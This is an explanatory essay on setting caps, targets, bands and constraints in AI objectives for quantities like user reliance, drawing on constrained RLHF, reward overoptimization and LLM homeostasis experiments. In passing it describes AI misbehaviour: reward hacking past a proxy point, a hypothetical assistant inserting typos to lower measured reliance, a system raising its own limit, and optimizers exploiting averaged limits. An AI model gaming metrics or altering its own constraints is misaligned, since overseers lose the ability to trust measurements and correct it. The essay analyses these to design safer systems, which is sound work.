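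Even when the harm from excess can be traded off against benefits, a fixed limit can be better than a penalty. Governments face this choice with pollution, where they can tax each tonne or limit the total. Weitzman's rule, which he applies in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), favours a tax if the marginal benefit curve for cleaner air is flatter than the marginal cost curve for cleaning it, and a limit if the benefit curve is steeper.

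Lowering reliance on the assistant avoids harm but makes the assistant less useful, and the designer may not know in advance how much usefulness will be lost. If each extra point of reliance does about the same harm as the last, she can set a penalty per point equal to that harm, and the system will allow more reliance only where the added usefulness outweighs the harm. If harm is slight up to 8 and severe beyond it, a limit is safer, because a penalty set slightly too low could let reliance reach 9.

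| What the designer believes | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| The outcome levels off but doesn't fall | Cap |
| The outcome peaks at a level she can estimate, and excess is a cost | Target |
| The outcome is nearly flat over a range, or she can't rank the levels within it | Band |
| Excess is a wrong, or harm rises steeply past some level | Constraint |
| The system can't reach the turning point | Maximise |

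A designer can also combine these forms. A chatbot's objective could reward warmth up to the level where more warmth stops adding comfort, and a constraint could rule out the much higher level at which the chatbot starts agreeing with people's delusions.

### Each person or the average

A limit can apply to every user or to the average user, and none of the four formulas shows which. If half the users are at 0 and half at 10, their average is 5. This meets a target of 5 perfectly, although not one user is anywhere near it. For any group,

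$$\text{average of } (x_i - t)^2 = (\bar{x} - t)^2 + \text{variance}$$

where $x_i$ is one person's level and $\bar{x}$ is the average. A target for the average includes only the first term, which is 0 here. A target for each person also includes the variance, which is 25.

Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score at or below zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that very safe replies can then offset unsafe ones. If one reply scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second reply is unsafe. One of their models met the limit while nearly half of its replies were unsafe, and further training under that limit didn't make it safer.

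They solve this by replacing every negative score with 0 before averaging. The two replies then average 2.5, and the average can reach 0 only if every reply is safe. Training with this version reduced the number of unsafe replies.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the limit on the average and applies a penalty only if the average exceeds it. The same two replies would bring no penalty. The paper argues that a limit on every possible reply would make training brittle, because the worst violation would dominate. This is a good objection to an absolute guarantee, but a weaker one to the training Peng and colleagues used, which averages the violations instead of using only the worst.

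The average in a test sample can also be within a limit when the average across all users exceeds it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore requires a high probability that the limit holds. Suppose the company tests 100 users of version D and finds an average reliance of 6.9, with a standard deviation of 2. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 7.2, which is above the limit, so D fails. With 2,500 users and the same average and standard deviation, the upper end is about 6.97, so D passes.

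But if reliance follows a bell curve, about 48% of those users are above 7. Minitab's *Setting a target value and lower and upper bounds in response optimization*, a guide to its statistics software, similarly warns that when the average for manufactured goods is close to a bound, some items will probably be outside it. If the company wanted no more than 5% of users above 7, the average would have to fall to about 3.7, which is below the lower limit of 4. It couldn't meet both limits by shifting everyone equally, so it would have to reduce reliance among the heaviest users and leave the others alone.

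Some people may be unable to meet an individual limit. *Personalized Nutrition Recommendations Using a Bayesian Mixture Model* (2026) describes patients who can't bring the nutrient levels in their bodies within the limits by following the recommended diets. Its method uses a smooth penalty near each limit instead of a strict rule. A designer could do the same for users who stay outside the band whatever the assistant does, provided that the excess is a drawback that can be weighed against benefits, not a wrong.

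Other constructs apply only to groups. If half a panel favours a proposal and half opposes it, the panel may be working well, and pushing every member towards indifference would remove a useful disagreement. For these constructs, a designer should set the limit for the group and measure the spread of opinions as well as the average.

Averages over time can mislead too. Ten hours with a companion chatbot on Saturday and none on other days averages less than an hour and a half a day. But a limit for every moment can be just as unreasonable. Pihlakas gives the example of an agent that keeps running between food and water to balance hunger and thirst perfectly, and gets too little of both.

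### How wide to make a band

Uncertainty about where harm begins can call for a wider or a narrower band, depending on what the band's upper edge marks. Suppose researchers think serious harm begins somewhere between 6 and 8. The edge belongs at 8 if it marks where harm is certain, and at 6 if it marks the last level known to be safe. A designer who regards the harm as a wrong should choose 6, while one who is willing to weigh it against benefits can use the percentile rule from the previous section to choose a level in between.

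Central banks have long experience with such ranges, because they try to keep inflation near a target they can't hit exactly. *Considerations Regarding Inflation Ranges* (Chung, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of range for the US Federal Reserve. An uncertainty range shows how far inflation is likely to stray from the target despite the bank's efforts. An operational range shows how far the bank might deliberately let it stray. Within an indifference range, the bank doesn't respond to inflation.

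Only the indifference range works like the band in the table of formulas. Chung and colleagues warn that the public could mistake the other two ranges for it, and an engineer could too. If researchers report that the best level is "between 4 and 7" because they can't locate it more precisely, an engineer might program a system to treat 4 and 7 as equally good.

Indifference also allows drift. In one of their simulations, people's long-term expectations of inflation started 0.2 points below the 2% target. Because the bank didn't respond within the range, neither expectations nor inflation returned to 2%. This result depends on the assumption that people judge future inflation only by past inflation. In other simulations with random shocks, the average and spread of inflation were similar with and without the range. Still, a designer can prevent drift by adding a slight pull towards the middle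 of the band and keeping the steep penalty outside it. With a pull of $0.1(x - 5.5)^2$, B would lose 0.03 points and D would lose 0.20, which breaks the tie in favour of B.

A band can also be too narrow for the precision of the measurement. If measured reliance varies by a point from week to week because of chance, a band from 4.9 to 5.1 would make the system change its behaviour almost every week. The Bank of Canada gives a similar reason for not reacting to every brief change in inflation.

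### When to revise it

Chung and colleagues recommend telling the public from the start that a range may need revision as the economy changes. By contrast, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that many AI alignment methods refine or constrain an objective but treat it as fixed once specified. A cap on reliance that suited last year's assistant may be too low for a more accurate one, or too high for a similar one that starts giving medical advice.

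Simon described how people may raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce. This works for someone selling a house, but it would be dangerous for an upper limit on harm, because the limit would loosen whenever the system had trouble staying below it. A designer should revise a limit when evidence about outcomes changes, not because the limit is inconvenient.

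She can set a date for the first review and name the events that would bring it forward, such as a new kind of user or a serious failure. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) likewise calls for AI systems whose objectives can change after failures in use. The review should rely on evidence that the system can't easily influence. Otherwise the system's own effects may raise the limit, as they raised the recalculated trust targets in the European incomes example.

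### Who sets the limits

If the company raised its upper limit on reliance from 7 to 9, the constraint would select C instead of D. A company that earns more from heavy users has a reason to prefer 9, and could defend it with the same formulas and software. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes the direct goals of an AI system's operator from social goals, and meeting the company's own limit achieves only the direct goals.

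Users have the best claim to set limits on harms that fall mainly on themselves. One person may want a chatty companion and another a brisk assistant. But people who have grown attached to a chatbot may raise their limit when they most need a low one, so a designer could apply reductions immediately and increases after a day. Regulators have a better claim where excess is wrong in itself or harms other people. A workable arrangement is for regulators to set the outer limits, the company to choose a default within them, and users to adjust it for themselves.

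The system should have no say. If it maximises usefulness and can also move the limit, it can simply move the limit to 9.

Some people will object that any limit is arbitrary. *Double Threshold Prioritarianism*, which defends using two thresholds to set health care priorities, finds this objection strongest for someone just under a threshold. Users at 6.9 and 7.1 are almost identical, yet only one of them counts as a problem under a constraint. A band with a squared penalty is gentler, since being 0.1 over the limit adds a penalty of only 0.01 points. Where a sharp limit is necessary, whoever sets it should publish their reasons for putting it there.

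The Bank of England shows how to divide responsibility for a target. The British government sets the inflation target, and the bank decides how to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than 1 percentage point, the bank must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining how it will bring inflation back to the target. An AI company could have a similar duty to explain publicly why its users had gone over a limit and what the company would do about it.

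### When to keep a plain maximise rule

Every limit is another number that designers can get wrong. In the second section's example, value was $12\sqrt{x} - x$, which peaks at a level of 36. If a system can't raise the level past 16, a cautious designer who caps it at 9 reduces the maximum value from 32 to 27 without preventing any harm.

Designers can therefore keep a plain maximise rule if the system cannot reach even the lowest plausible turning point. For example, ten days of reordered feeds changed people's feelings towards the other party by only about 2 points out of 100. If animosity is at 75 and nobody thinks the best level is above 50, a system with such a small effect can safely reduce animosity as much as possible.

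Research on human decisions also gives some support to maximising. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of work and found that settling for "good enough" typically does worse than optimising when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. When people don't know these, settling can be highly effective. A designer is closer to the first situation if they have good data over the system's whole range, but is in the second if the system may go beyond that data.

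The case for maximising is weaker for a system that is likely to become more powerful. In the example above, a later version might be able to push the level past 36. The designer could prevent this with a constraint at 16, the highest level in her data. The constraint would make no difference while the system couldn't exceed 16, and she would have to look at new evidence before letting a stronger version go higher.

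## Whether optimisers keep a quantity within bounds

A designer who writes a limit into an objective still has to train a system to stay within it. Training can only reward some behaviour more than other behaviour, so the limit usually becomes a penalty. The system will still exceed the limit if the penalty is too small, and will lose more usefulness than necessary if the penalty is too large.

### From a limit to a penalty

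Suppose an assistant's usefulness is $20x - x^2$, where $x$ is how heavily users rely on it, from 0 to 10. Usefulness rises all the way to 10, but the company wants reliance to stay at or below 7. It trains the assistant to maximise

$$20x - x^2 - \mu(x - 7)$$

where $\mu$ is the penalty per point of reliance. The assistant does best at $x = 10 - \mu/2$. A fixed penalty of 6 therefore gives a reliance of exactly 7, while 4 gives 8 and 8 gives 6. The company can't easily choose the right penalty in advance, because it depends on how much usefulness each point of reliance brings.

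A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty that adjusts during training. It rises while the system breaks the limit, falls while the system keeps it, and never drops below zero:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ \mu + \eta(x - 7))$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly it changes. With a step size of 1 and an assistant that adapts fully to each penalty, training would go like this:

| Round | Penalty per point | Reliance | Excess over 7 | Next penalty |
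|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.75 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 7.375 | 0.375 | 5.625 |

The excess halves each round as the penalty approaches 6. If a better version of the assistant had usefulness $24x - x^2$, a fixed penalty of 6 would let reliance rise to 9, but the multiplier would increase to 10 and bring reliance back to 7.

The step size also matters. If it were 4, the penalty would alternate forever between 0 and 12, and reliance between 10 and 4. Reliance would average 7, although it would never be near that value.

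Developers already use a similar rule to stop a language model from drifting too far from the version they started with. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trace it to work from 2019. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and start with a target of 0.5 and a penalty weight of 0.2. If drift reaches 0.8, it is 60% over the target, but the rule counts any excess above 20% as 20%. With a step size of 0.1, the weight therefore rises by only 2%, to 0.204, and such small steps help to prevent wild swings.

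### Stopping where a reward stops helping

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Past some level, higher scores can come with worse replies. Moskovitz and colleagues call this level the proxy point and tried to make training stop there.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a real person's reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging six automatic measures of wording and variety.

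To find the proxy points, they trained models to maximise each reward on its own and tracked quality during training. In both cases quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both rewards together, and used its highest point to set the thresholds at 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent.

They compared five ways of training:

| Training method | How it did |
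|---|---|
| Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a limit on drift | Worse than the two best methods |
| Penalise squared distance from the thresholds, with fixed weights | Worse than the two best methods |
| Maximise the rewards but keep each below its threshold | Kept the limits, but training was unstable and quality lower |
| Stay close to the original model, with each reward at least at its threshold | Second best, with intent drifting past its threshold |
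| Stay close to the original model, with each reward exactly at its threshold | Best by a small margin |

The exact version works because its multiplier can become negative. Suppose the multiplier for intent is 0.02, the step size is 1, and the intent score is 0.52 when the target is 0.48. The multiplier falls by 0.04 to −0.02, so training rewards a lower intent score. If the target is only a minimum, the multiplier can't fall below zero, and other rewards may keep pushing the score up.

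The unstable version both rewarded and limited the scores. A designer who rewards a chatbot's warmth and also limits it might have the same problem. It may be easier to make something else the main goal and use warmth only as a constraint.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tried thresholds 10% lower and 10% higher. Quality was lower in both cases, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on where the thresholds were set and didn't come only from using constraints. But they had chosen the quality measure so that it would fall when either reward went too high, and they did not ask people to rate the replies. The experiment therefore shows that training can stop near a known peak, but not that people would prefer the result.

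These rewards failed because, past some point, a higher score no longer meant more of the quality it stood for. The same training method could in principle handle a construct that is itself harmful in excess, since it only needs the level at which outcomes begin to fall. But researchers have to keep measuring the outcome to find that level. Moskovitz and colleagues could calculate their outcome in moments, whereas the effects of trust or attachment may take months to appear.

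### What newer training methods add

Later researchers have mainly made constrained training more predictable and reduced the computation it needs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared its own method with that of Moskovitz and colleagues. It replaced their two hand-made rewards with a learned reward model, and located the proxy point with a "gold" model that stood in for people's judgments.

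Much of the other work builds on Safe RLHF, a 2024 method that maximises helpfulness while limiting harm. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), Safe RLHF takes a lot of computation because it trains one model to score helpfulness, another to score harm, and then the language model itself. The paper instead adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse replies.

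Another problem is that a quantity can keep swinging, as reliance did between 10 and 4. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the usual guarantee covers only the average of all the models produced during training, while a company releases just one of them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a method with a guarantee for the last model, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

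A developer can also apply a limit without retraining the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that the problem then reduces to finding one number, the multiplier $\lambda$. If $r$ is a reply's helpfulness and $c$ its harm, the best policy gives more weight to replies with a higher net reward, $r - \lambda c$. In the simplest version, it multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r - \lambda c}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

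Suppose a model is initially equally likely to give either of two replies. One has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm of 2, and the other has a helpfulness of 2 and no harm. With $\lambda = 0$, the model gives the harmful reply 73% of the time, for an average harm of 1.46. With $\lambda = 0.5$, both replies have a net reward of 2, so the model gives each half the time and average harm is 1. If the limit on average harm is 1, the model meets it exactly, even though half its replies have a harm of 2.

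*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* explains that many researchers replace a limit on each reply with a limit on the average to make training feasible. Peng and colleagues' method of averaging only the violations, described in the previous section, is a partial remedy.

Some of the tests are very small. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its method on a language model with 70 million parameters, using a single consumer graphics card. These methods also limit harmfulness, where less is always better, whereas trust and warmth can be too low as well as too high. Success in keeping harm below a maximum is therefore weak evidence that training can keep a social construct between two limits.

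### Language models told to hold a target

Instead of training a limit into a language model, a designer could simply tell the model about it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep quantities steady over runs of 100 steps. They told the models how the task worked and gave them the current levels and a reward after each step. There were four tasks:

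| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable harvest | Harvest potatoes while leaving enough to regrow | Claude took too much, and GPT-4o mini often took too little |
| One target | Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Mostly successful |
| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near 100 | Both models sometimes raised one level far beyond its target |
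| Two goals with diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals | Both models often put everything into one goal |

In one run with two targets, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within 6 points of their targets for the first few steps. It then began to raise the second level, and from step 31 it mostly increased each addition by 5, from 15 to 20 to 25 and so on, up to 325. By the end, the second level was 10,978 points above its target of 100, while the first was 3 points above its target. In another run, the model kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps before the second level rose out of control.

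The task is not difficult. A one-line rule, "consume what is missing, and nothing if the level is too high", would never add to an excess. The models could follow such a rule for one target, so they seem to have understood it but failed to keep applying it to two. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in a related article, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that models usually don't recover once they start to fail. This is partly due to the task, because the models could stop adding to an excess but could not reduce it. A level that is too high can fall only by chance, and by no more than 7 points a step in the published extracts.

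Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no failure rates, so their claim that the failures are systematic is hard to judge. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the failures. In one published run, the two goals ended at 1,076 and 154, and in another at 125 and 1,105. Averaged across both runs, the goals come to about 600 and 630, which looks balanced. This is a good reason not to average the totals, but they could still have reported how many runs failed.

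One possible explanation is that a model copies the pattern of its own recent actions, which fits the steady increases of 5. Another is that developers train models on weighted sums of rewards, which can favour putting everything into one goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested neither explanation. Their instructions told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged maximising even though the rewards fell when a level was too high. Telling the models to balance the two goals with diminishing returns helped noticeably, but the run that ended at 125 and 1,105 included that hint.

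Both models were small and are now well behind the best, and nobody appears to have published a replication on current models. The result is still a reason not to rely on instructions alone over a long task. Where a system's actions have measurable effects, an ordinary program can check the quantity at each step and block any action that would take it past the limit.

### Agents with an aspiration instead of a maximum

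Heitzig and colleagues propose a more fundamental change in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their agent receives an aspiration, which is a range for the expected total of one or more quantities. It looks for courses of action whose expected totals lie within that range, then chooses among them by other criteria, such as safety.

Suppose an assistant has to send a user between 4 and 6 reminders over two days, and can send up to 5 a day. An agent that maximised reminders would send 10, while an agent with an aspiration of 4 to 6 would gain nothing from sending a seventh. The second agent can send any number on the first day, because it can still reach the range on the next. If it prefers to spread the reminders out, it might send 3 on the first day, which leaves an aspiration of 1 to 3 for the second.

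The assistant could have a second aspiration, such as taking 10 to 20 minutes of the user's time. It never adds the two quantities into one score, so it can't make up for taking an hour by sending the perfect number of reminders. A quantilizer, by contrast, ranks its ordinary actions by a single score and picks at random from, say, the best tenth. Heitzig and colleagues consider a single score too restrictive for many uses.

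Keeping the expected total within the range doesn't rule out extremes. If the assistant tosses a coin and sends either no reminders or 10, the expected number is 5, which is within the range, but the user always gets too few or too many. A criterion that favours predictable results would prevent this. An agent that picks the most useful option within its aspiration, however, may again end up at the edge of the range.

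The method also requires a model of the agent's world in which the agent can observe everything relevant and knows the probability of each result of its actions. A designer can write such a model for reminders, but nobody has one for how a chatbot's replies will affect a user's trust over the next year.

### Keeping the limit and still doing harm

A multiplier doesn't stop a system from settling right at the limit. In the reliance example, the multiplier starts to fall as soon as reliance drops below 7, and optimising for usefulness then raises reliance again. The company therefore still needs the safety margin described in the previous section.

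A penalty that keeps rising while measured reliance is above the limit also increases the assistant's incentive to lower the measurement without reducing actual reliance. Suppose the company measures reliance by how often users accept the assistant's text without editing it. The assistant could add a typo to every reply, so that users correct the typo and still follow the advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing finished systems with human judgments that were not used in training. For example, the company could interview a sample of users about decisions they made with the assistant's help.

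Limits on the average create an incentive to treat a few people badly. In the previous section's example, version D of the assistant had a usefulness of 65 and a reliance of 6.9, while version C had 70 and 9. If the limit of 7 applies only to the average, the company can give C to one user in 21 and D to the rest. Average reliance is then 7, and average usefulness rises from 65 to 65.24. A system that maximises usefulness under this limit would choose this mixture over giving everyone D, even though it puts one user in 21 far into the harmful range.

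Finally, a multiplier adapts the penalty but not the limit, so designers still have to revise an outdated limit. They may need to do this for the reasons in the previous section, and also when they change another part of the objective. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best threshold for each of their two rewards depended on the other, and that choosing the thresholds together worked better than choosing them separately. A company that adds a reward for warmth may therefore need to revisit its limit on reliance.

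### From training runs to social constructs

No published study appears to show a deployed AI system keeping a social construct, such as trust or attachment, within set limits. The training experiments controlled automatic scores for text, and the homeostasis tests used invented quantities. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings towards the other party by reordering real feeds, but didn't try to hold those feelings at a chosen level. Kirk and colleagues kept each chatbot's warmth fixed for a month and didn't adjust it in response to users' attachment.

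Moving from text scores to social constructs is likely to be difficult, partly because a program can score a reply immediately, while researchers may need weeks to survey users. Suppose each measurement of reliance in the first example arrived two rounds late. Reliance would stay at 10 for three rounds while the company waited for data. The penalty would then keep rising in response to outdated measurements, and by the seventh round it would have pushed reliance down to 4.75, well below the limit of 7. Smaller steps would reduce the overshoot but leave users above the limit for longer.
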